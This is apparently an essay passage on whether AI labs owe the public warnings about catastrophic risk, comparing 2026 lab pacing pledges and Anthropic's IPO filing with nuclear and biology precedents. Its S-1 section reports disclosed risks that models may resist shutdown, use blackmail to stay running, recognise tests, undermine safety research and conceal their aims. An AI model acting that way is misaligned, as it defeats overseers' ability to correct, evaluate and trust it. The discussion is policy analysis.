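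Amodei offers such a condition. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But no outsider can check what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how Amodei would find out he was wrong. Anthropic also carried on after Evan Hubinger admitted that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence. A more useful condition would be an event that others could observe, such as a model escaping from a test, with someone outside the company deciding whether it had happened.

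Amodei gives three reasons for not pausing: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be safe. Only the first belongs to the race argument. Mowshowitz, following a request by the blogger Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. This is a good question for any lab, because the answer shows whether the lab is continuing because of its rivals. A lab that would not want even that pause would continue without rivals, so it should not use them as its defence.

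### What the labs have promised

On July 28, 2026, employees of the labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

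The Decoder noted that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman had already said after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

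In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, without waiting for anyone else. His other two steps depend on other people. Companies in democratic countries would have to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would have to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

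Altman promised to admit evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added a day later that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but the details still needed work.

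Others were less impressed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times in China called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development. By December, Mowshowitz was reporting that the labs had let evaluators in but had not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property.

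On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

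Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. The law would also let authorities block training of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

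Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at the 14-day wait. He assumed, generously in his view, that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic past the point where it could still stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each would give humanity 84 extra days. He had earlier compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thought that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

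His sum leaves out the six-week delay, and Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first step. A more practical complaint is that outsiders cannot verify any of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The article accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also mentions an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. The new promise drops that condition but lets Anthropic decide when it has done enough.

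This change matters more than the length of the delay. If the leading labs are only a few months apart, a six-week delay is a real concession, and Anthropic made it without a law or an agreement with its rivals. A lab can evidently slow down a little on its own. Once it has done so, competition alone is not a good enough reason to refuse to slow down a little more.

### Whether a warning excuses carrying on

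People who want the labs to stop usually want them to warn the public as well. Häggström supports a policy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Alexander has argued against. Stopping would have much less effect if a lab didn't explain why, because governments and rivals might conclude that it had run out of money.

Individuals can stop too, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left the atomic bomb project. Asianet Newsable reported that Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in September 2026, warned that AI "has the potential to kill us all", and called for an end to the "manic race". Because he has left, his warning is hard to dismiss as an excuse for continuing the work.

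A lab that keeps working towards AGI because it believes somebody else would build it anyway has its own reason to warn the public. In the example, an even race is worth running if the chance that somebody else would build it is 90%, but not if it is 70%. Voters who understood the danger might push their governments to restrain every lab, so a frank warning is one of the few things a company can do to lower that chance. A lab that regrets the race but says little about the danger helps to preserve the conditions it uses to justify racing.

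A company that blames competition for the risks it takes, and then opposes rules that would also bind its competitors, is using its warning as an excuse. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, complained in September that tech companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, as Axios reported.

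## How physicists and biologists argued about warning the public

Physicists in the 1940s and biologists since the 1970s also had to decide whether to tell the public that their work might be dangerous. Some told only their colleagues, some told only officials, and some published a warning before anyone was harmed. Signers of the 2023 extinction statement ranked AI beside nuclear war and pandemics, and we know a good deal about what experts in those two fields said and to whom.

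### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs when Edward Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Hans Bethe, who later headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, recalled the scene in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Air is mostly nitrogen, and the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released could then heat the surrounding nitrogen until the reaction spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists also worried about the hydrogen in the oceans, according to the science magazine Nautilus. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

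Bethe studied the problem and found ignition of the atmosphere "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos, which he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up in a classified report, LA-602. They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if each new region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The losses are large because hot electrons radiate energy, and air is so transparent that most of the radiation escapes.

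Where the three men lacked data, they deliberately assumed the worst. For example, they supposed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a high figure for nitrogen. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, according to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but by their figures, heating a large enough ball of air that much would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material burned with perfect efficiency. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. The men still called further work on the subject "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and they had little experimental data.

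Bethe insisted that it was "absolutely clear" before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945 that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a stage at which the physicists could not rule out ignition, and it dates the report LA-602 to the year after the test. The full written argument against ignition was in that report, so it came after three bombs had exploded.

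Compton's beliefs are harder to establish. In 1959 he told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". According to Horgan, Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after the odds of disaster came out slightly below one in three million. Inside Science gives the figure as three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. He also said that Compton had never seen his calculations, or Konopinski's better ones.

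If Compton did have a threshold of three in a million, it was very strict by the standards of AI. A 10% risk of extinction is more than 30,000 times as high. But about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so even Compton's threshold meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, and nobody outside the project had any say in whether to take that risk.

Bethe had a good reason not to warn the public, since he thought there was nothing to warn them about. The physicists also tried to show that the risk was negligible before they took it, which is roughly what Häggström asks of AI developers, but no outsider could check their work. An AI lab could defend its silence in the same way only if it had a similar calculation, and nobody has one for AGI.

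### The Franck Report and its six copies

By the spring of 1945, several scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory were much more worried about what governments would do with the bomb. The physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven that finished its report on June 11. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), the committee members described themselves as a "small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They therefore felt it their "duty" to urge that the political problems be taken seriously.

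This is close to the argument that having knowledge the public lacks creates a duty to warn. But the Chicago scientists wrote to a committee appointed by the Secretary of War, not to the public. Their document was marked SECRET, existed in six copies, and carried a notice that the Espionage Act prohibited showing it to anyone unauthorised.

The Franck Report of June 1945 warned mainly of an arms race. Because the basic physics was common knowledge, it argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, and that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later. The report's technical forecast was less accurate. It suggested that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, but the Trinity bomb, tested five weeks later, was already about that powerful.

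Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, before using it against Japan. They also doubted that Americans would support dropping it on a city if they knew what it did. The scientists evidently thought public opinion mattered, but they had no lawful way to inform the public.

The Chicago scientists' proposal also came too late. The officials advising on the bomb had concluded on June 1 that the United States should use it as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, then considered the proposal and replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

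Readers outside the government got the report in May 1946, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a censored version. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) traced what the censors had removed. Some cuts concerned thorium, which had plausible military importance. Others were purely political, such as a remark that the way the world first learned of the bomb could be of "fateful importance". Wellerstein later found a copy with a sentence so heavily crossed out that he had to reconstruct it. In that sentence, the scientists said they feared that using the bomb early and unannounced might lead other nations to see America as something like a new Germany.

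### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the bomb programme and served on Franck's committee, tried to reach the president directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) opens by saying that discoveries "of which the people of the United States are not aware" could soon affect their welfare. It then asks Truman not to use the bomb unless he has published detailed surrender terms and Japan has refused them. Sixty-nine others at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version, dated July 17.

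The public's ignorance of the bomb was central to Szilard's case for speaking out. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues at other sites that this ignorance "increases our responsibility in this matter", because only those who had worked on the bomb could form an opinion. He also pointed out that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, even though protesting would have put their lives at risk. The scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure.

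Some staff at the Clinton Laboratories in Tennessee drafted a counter-petition, arguing that soldiers were part of the nation too and were entitled to a weapon that could save their lives. Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition at Los Alamos, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure and knew too little about politics.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to Groves's deputy, who gave it to Groves. Groves did not send it to the War Department until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Truman never saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

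Meanwhile, Groves was looking for grounds to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act. In a letter reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, he asked Winston Churchill's science adviser about the adviser's meeting with Szilard two years earlier. Groves found nothing he could use. The other signers had less protection than a famous physicist. Postwar government lists classify them as "Important" or "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' contents, infers that officials used them for retaliation. Few of the signers kept working in the weapons industry, though for some this was their own choice.

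After the war Szilard tried to publish the petition in the journal *Science*. The Army at first raised no objection to declassifying the text, but then asked him to make it secret again and warned that publishing it might breach his contract with the University of Chicago. He complained to the university's chancellor that the Army's definition of "secret" included information "injurious to the prestige of any governmental activity". The Army had by then published much of the method for making the bomb, and Szilard mentioned in the same letter that he had opposed even the authorised release of technical information.

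Szilard's experience is a problem for anyone who thinks insiders should warn the government instead of the public. He followed the chain of command, and someone in the middle of it who disagreed with him held on to his petition. De George would say that an employee who has exhausted the internal channels may go public. In July 1945, going public would have revealed the bomb to Japan during a war and probably sent Szilard to prison. Few people would say he was obliged to do it.

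### Rotblat leaves, and the scientists go public

Joseph Rotblat stopped working on the bomb, which was the other course open to a worried scientist. He had joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In March 1944, he heard Groves say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year, it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project, and he asked to go home.

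Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that he easily showed most of it was invented, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his resignation warned nobody when he sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

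Rotblat later asked other scientists why they had stayed on the Manhattan Project. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations would come true. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

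This is an uncomfortable precedent for the race argument. Fear of a German bomb was a good reason to start the project, and many of the scientists who stayed had given it as their main reason, but they found new reasons to continue once Germany was no longer a rival.

The scientists could speak more freely after Hiroshima because the bomb's existence was no longer a secret. They took turns going to Washington and met senators three times a week, according to the American Physical Society. They opposed a bill that would have left the military with too much control of atomic energy, and Truman withdrew his support for it before the end of November 1945. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947. In Britain, Rotblat organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good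 and evil uses of nuclear energy.

The most famous warning was about the hydrogen bomb. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They acknowledged that no expert was certain of the worst outcome, but wrote that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". Rotblat signed it, and so did Percy Bridgman, who had earlier argued that scientists should not have to answer for the uses of their discoveries.

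The Russell-Einstein Manifesto described the harm at some length, was frank about what nobody knew, and told readers what to ask their governments for. The labs' 2023 sentence does none of these things. The manifesto's eleven signatories could be frank partly because none of them was asking to keep building hydrogen bombs.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists gave a warning much earlier. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, researchers heard about a new way to cut up DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into what became known as recombinant DNA. Some worried about the bacteria that would carry this DNA. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and a strain with genes from a tumour virus might conceivably escape and spread cancer.

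The participants voted to raise the matter with the US National Academy of Sciences and, by a much narrower margin, to make their letter public. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who had chaired the meeting, published it in *Science* that September. They conceded that nobody had established any hazard, but thought it prudent to take the possibility seriously. Many biologists who agreed that there was something to worry about would therefore have preferred not to tell the public.

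In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Berg had already put off an experiment of his own, which would have inserted DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, after other scientists objected. The group published its request as a letter in leading journals and held a press conference. They admitted that they were judging potential risks, not demonstrated ones, and that scientists would lose worthwhile experiments by waiting.

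The moratorium was voluntary, and scientists generally observed it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should happen next. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, such as special laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They still ruled out a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

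Admirers of Asilomar tend to remember that scientists restrained themselves, while critics point out who took part. The organisers had chosen to discuss laboratory safety and leave aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, so they had defined the problem before the public heard much about it. Senator Edward Kennedy commended scientists for considering the consequences of their work, but he thought this was inadequate because they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. He said they were making public policy and "making it in private".

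The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a little more say in the decision. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments, and in the summer of 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which scientists argued against each other. The city council asked for a temporary halt to that work and set up a review board of local people. After hearing evidence for several months, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council made its advice law in February 1977.

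Some scientists had dreaded the hearings because they expected laypeople to panic, but the board's conclusions were more moderate than they had feared. This one case, in a university city, doesn't show that the public would respond as calmly to a warning about extinction, but it counts against the idea that technical dangers are too difficult to explain to the people exposed to them. The hearings also came closer than Asilomar to the consent Häggström asks for, although the bacteria could have spread beyond the city.

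The feared accidents did not happen. Researchers tested some of the dangers and found them smaller than they had imagined, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to think that the alarm had been a mistake. That judgment seems unfair, because Berg and his colleagues had said only that nobody knew whether the bacteria were dangerous, and the pause delayed research only modestly. But any lab that warns about AGI must expect the same criticism if no catastrophe follows.

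### The bird flu papers

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study human flu. One was a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus, and the other was a hybrid that carried one H5N1 gene. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed nearly 60% of those confirmed to have caught it. The true rate was probably lower because mild cases often go uncounted. Even a strain that was only a fraction as deadly would be a catastrophe if it spread like seasonal flu.

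The researchers believed that their results were a warning, since they suggested that a natural virus could acquire the same ability. They wanted people who monitor flu to know which mutations to look for. Nobody was trying to hide the danger, but people disagreed about how much to publish, because a description that helps someone recognise a dangerous virus might help someone else make one.

In December 2011, a board that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended that the two teams publish their general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Opponents replied that health officials needed the details, and that nobody had a workable system for sharing them only with the right people. The following month, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, but the pause lasted about a year.

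The board changed its mind in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more from the researchers. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* and *Science* published them within three months. The Dutch government had meanwhile insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad.

The dispute shows that a warning can come late even when everyone is fairly open. Public money paid for the experiments, but the board considered them only after scientists had made the viruses. It could still decide which details readers would see, but not whether the public should run the risk of an accident. An AI lab that warned people about a model only after training it would leave them in a similar position.

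The bird flu case also shows that it is usually possible to warn people about a danger without telling them how to create it. While the methods were still unpublished, newspapers reported that scientists had made a bird flu virus spread through the air and that some experts considered this reckless. People could form an opinion about the work without knowing which mutations were involved.

### Mirror life

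The most recent warning came in December 2024, when 38 scientists wrote in *Science* about the dangers of mirror bacteria, which no one could yet make. Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would have them reversed. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with little to stop it spreading.

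"Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take large advances. It nonetheless recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders make clear they would not pay for the work, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article so that other scientists could check the reasoning. Kate Adamala, a lead author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

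Since then, scientists have argued mainly about how far the research should go, including at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists who work on them do not want a ban on mirror bacteria to extend to their field. It is unclear whether the restraint will hold, because nobody has yet had to give up making a mirror bacterium when they were close to being able to.

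Adamala and her colleagues publicly warned of a possible catastrophe years in advance, on theoretical grounds, and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. Much of the advice AI labs receive from their critics is to do the same. But the mirror bacteria warning required about as little sacrifice as such a warning could, because there was no product to withdraw and hardly anyone's living depended on the work.

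### How well the comparison with AI holds

The scientists differed from the AI labs in what evidence they had, who funded their work and how many others could do it.

| Case | Evidence when scientists raised the concern | Who paid for the work | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942 | A question that calculation could answer | US government | One secret project, as far as its members knew |
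| Recombinant DNA, 1973–74 | Almost no data | Mostly public funders | Many university laboratories |
| H5N1, 2011 | Finished experiments on ferrets | Mostly public funders | A few flu laboratories |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Reasoning from known biology | Mostly public funders and foundations | Nobody yet |
| AGI, 2026 | Tests of current models, break-ins and expert judgement | Mostly private investors and customers | A handful of companies, if anyone |

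A lab cannot easily justify silence by saying it lacks proof. Berg had less evidence that recombinant bacteria would hurt anybody than OpenAI now has that its models can break into another company, and he still thought it was his job to say something. But he had a good chance of finding out whether the danger was real. Biologists could test whether a weakened bacterium survived in the gut, just as Konopinski could calculate how fast hot air loses energy. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a superintelligent system escapes human control. A warning about AI is therefore less certain, but labs also lose the best reason for keeping quiet, which is that the answer will arrive soon.

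Ownership probably matters more, and Berg thought so too. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists at Asilomar came from public institutions and could speak freely, and that once corporate scientists dominated a field it would "simply be too late". Corporate scientists have dominated AI for some years, so by Berg's standard it is already too late for that field.

The history is a bit more complicated than Berg suggests. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA methods in November 1974, only months after the inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed his letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The Manhattan Project had no customers, yet its scientists were the least free to speak. Money hasn't kept the heads of AI labs from talking about extinction either. But Berg and Adamala each gave up or postponed their own experiments,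 whereas the labs have mostly continued their work after warning about it, apart from some short pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay. Revenue seems to discourage stopping more than it discourages speaking, although a company may well choose its words with its customers in mind.

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for an AI lab than it was for Szilard. He could not mention the danger without revealing that the bomb existed, whereas anyone can already talk to a chatbot. A lab may still have details it should withhold, such as a method for getting a model to design a pathogen, but it can warn the public without disclosing them, as Szilard tried to do after the war.

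Biologists had stronger reasons to observe Berg's moratorium than AI labs would have to observe a pause. A biologist who waited six months lost little, and she knew that her rivals were waiting too, because they published their work and depended on the same few funders. Anyone who broke the moratorium risked her reputation with the people who decided on her next grant. An AI lab that ignored a pause would face no such funder, and its investors might approve. However, a handful of AI companies should find it easier to agree on a pause than the many laboratories that observed the moratorium.

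## How far the labs have told the public what they believe

The labs' obvious reply to the claim that they owe the public a warning is that they have already given one. The heads of three frontier labs signed a public statement about extinction in 2023 and have kept talking about the danger since, whereas Szilard's petition ended up in a secret file. If these warnings are enough, the labs have met their duty.

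The reply works only if the labs' public statements match what their people believe. If a company's leaders expect a one-in-four chance of disaster, they have not warned the public by saying only that AI carries some risk.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X late on September 8, 2026, according to The National. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon thought that neither company was acting responsibly. He believed that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but thought they must win the race because no rival would be as careful.

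He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private. In the passage quoted in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he named no executive and did not compare any public remark with a private one. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes it harder to suspect him of talking up the company's value.

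Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him within a day. Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead whose estimate of more than 10% came up earlier, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI models, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within the next few years. He said companies carry on because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. He added that researchers cannot reliably align these systems and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

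Marks began by saying that he was writing in a personal capacity, not on behalf of Anthropic. The press reports quote no such disclaimer from Hubinger, who wrote "we" when he described the belief and "I personally" when he gave the number. Hubinger's post is therefore the closest thing to a statement of what Anthropic's staff think, but Anthropic did not issue it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded when reporters asked for comment.

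These posts show that some well-placed people at Anthropic take extinction seriously and will say so under their own names. They are much weaker evidence of what everyone else believes. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and only two of them replied. Both work on safety, which attracts people who are already worried. Marks presumably knows many senior colleagues, but his claim that the more senior are more concerned is based on impression rather than a count. Coxon could speak about OpenAI only as a former employee, and none of the three had inside knowledge of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

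They also agree less than the headlines suggested. Someone who thinks AI "could" kill everyone may put the chance at 1% or 50%. Only Hubinger gave a figure, and his covers the next ten years, while Coxon was talking about the much nearer end of the decade.

No one has systematically measured what lab employees privately believe. More than a thousand people signed the July letter about tools for slowing AI development, but someone could sign it out of concern about hacking or jobs. Any lab could test the claims of both Coxon and Marks in a week by surveying its staff anonymously and breaking down the results by seniority.

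### What the executives have said in public

Without such a survey, the best available check on Coxon's claim is what the executives themselves have said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Hubinger's figure is "more than 10%", so Amodei's public estimate is at least as alarming as that of the employee who supposedly revealed what the lab privately believes.

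Amodei told CNN that his old estimate was "not all that high". If he had his published range in mind, he meant odds of between one in ten and one in four. Most people would call that terrifyingly high for the end of humanity, and would not board a plane at a hundredth of the risk. His phrasing is a fairly good example of what Coxon complained about, although he said it publicly and anyone could look up the number.

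Sam Altman's public remarks varied within a few weeks. In a Bloomberg interview at the start of September 2026, he attributed some of the public's unease about AI to the industry, which he said had "done a terrible job" of explaining the benefits. Later that month, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, he said that even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable", and that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. He may well have meant both, but someone who heard only one of these remarks would have concluded that people worry too much or too little about AI, depending on which one it was.

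Altman's remark also omits the most useful fact, which is whether he thinks the actual risk is higher or lower than the 10% he condemned. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. At the time, OpenAI was training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The executives have each stated their belief in catastrophic risk at least once, so they do not seem to be hiding it. But they play it down at other times, and the public has no way of knowing which statements to rely on.

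### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which makes it a better test of candour than an interview. Anthropic sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, revised it five times and published it on October 26, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Shortly after Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had asked how the company's lawyers would handle what it called "a doozy of a risk factor".

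Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about advanced AI systems that people develop or run without enough safeguards and oversight. Anthropic acknowledges concerns, including some "within our organization", that such systems "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if they were "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy".

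The prospectus's wording and Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe" can both be true, but they give very different impressions. The prospectus suggests that some employees are worried, while Hubinger's post suggests that the company as a whole is. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, Hubinger's post gives the more accurate impression. The lawyers could fairly reply that Anthropic has never polled its staff, as far as anyone knows, and that a company should not claim a collective belief it cannot prove.

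Anthropic's filing seems to give no probability of catastrophe. Several newspapers quoted its most alarming lines, but none quoted a probability from it. Nolan used Amodei's own estimate, which he had given elsewhere.

The filing is much more specific about how things could go wrong. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that its models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation. The company also admits that models may notice when they are being tested, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Models sometimes acquire unexpected abilities, which Anthropic might not discover until after release. Because Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, a badly behaved model could undermine the research meant to detect its misbehavior. Anthropic expects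 that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at concealing their aims.

An outsider could hardly have learned most of this alone. Hansson would want non-experts to hear it because it concerns the chance that the experts are wrong.

### Whose loss the prospectus describes

Most of the harm described in the risk section is to Anthropic. If models improve too fast for the company to install proper safeguards, this could lead to accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". A serious accident at another lab might bring "public backlash" against the whole industry. A catastrophe might also be too large for the world's insurers to cover.

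The prospectus describes these dangers by their effect on the business partly because a prospectus has to explain how each danger could hurt investors. But this approach is strange when the danger is extinction, since there would be no public left to turn against the company and no insurer left to pay claims.

The filing's sentence on existential risk went first to investors, who have little financial reason to act on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing on his blog, thezvi, jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Someone who fears a recession can buy bonds instead of shares, but no investment pays out after human extinction, so he is right that investors gain nothing by taking it into account.

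Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against other aims. According to the prospectus cover in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these include "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". If the company's own account of the danger is right, that means all of humanity. Anthropic thus accepts that it has to weigh everyone's interests, though the passage does not mention a duty to inform the public.

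### Whether the filing is frank or muted

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He adds that it plays down how much it would be willing to give up for safety.

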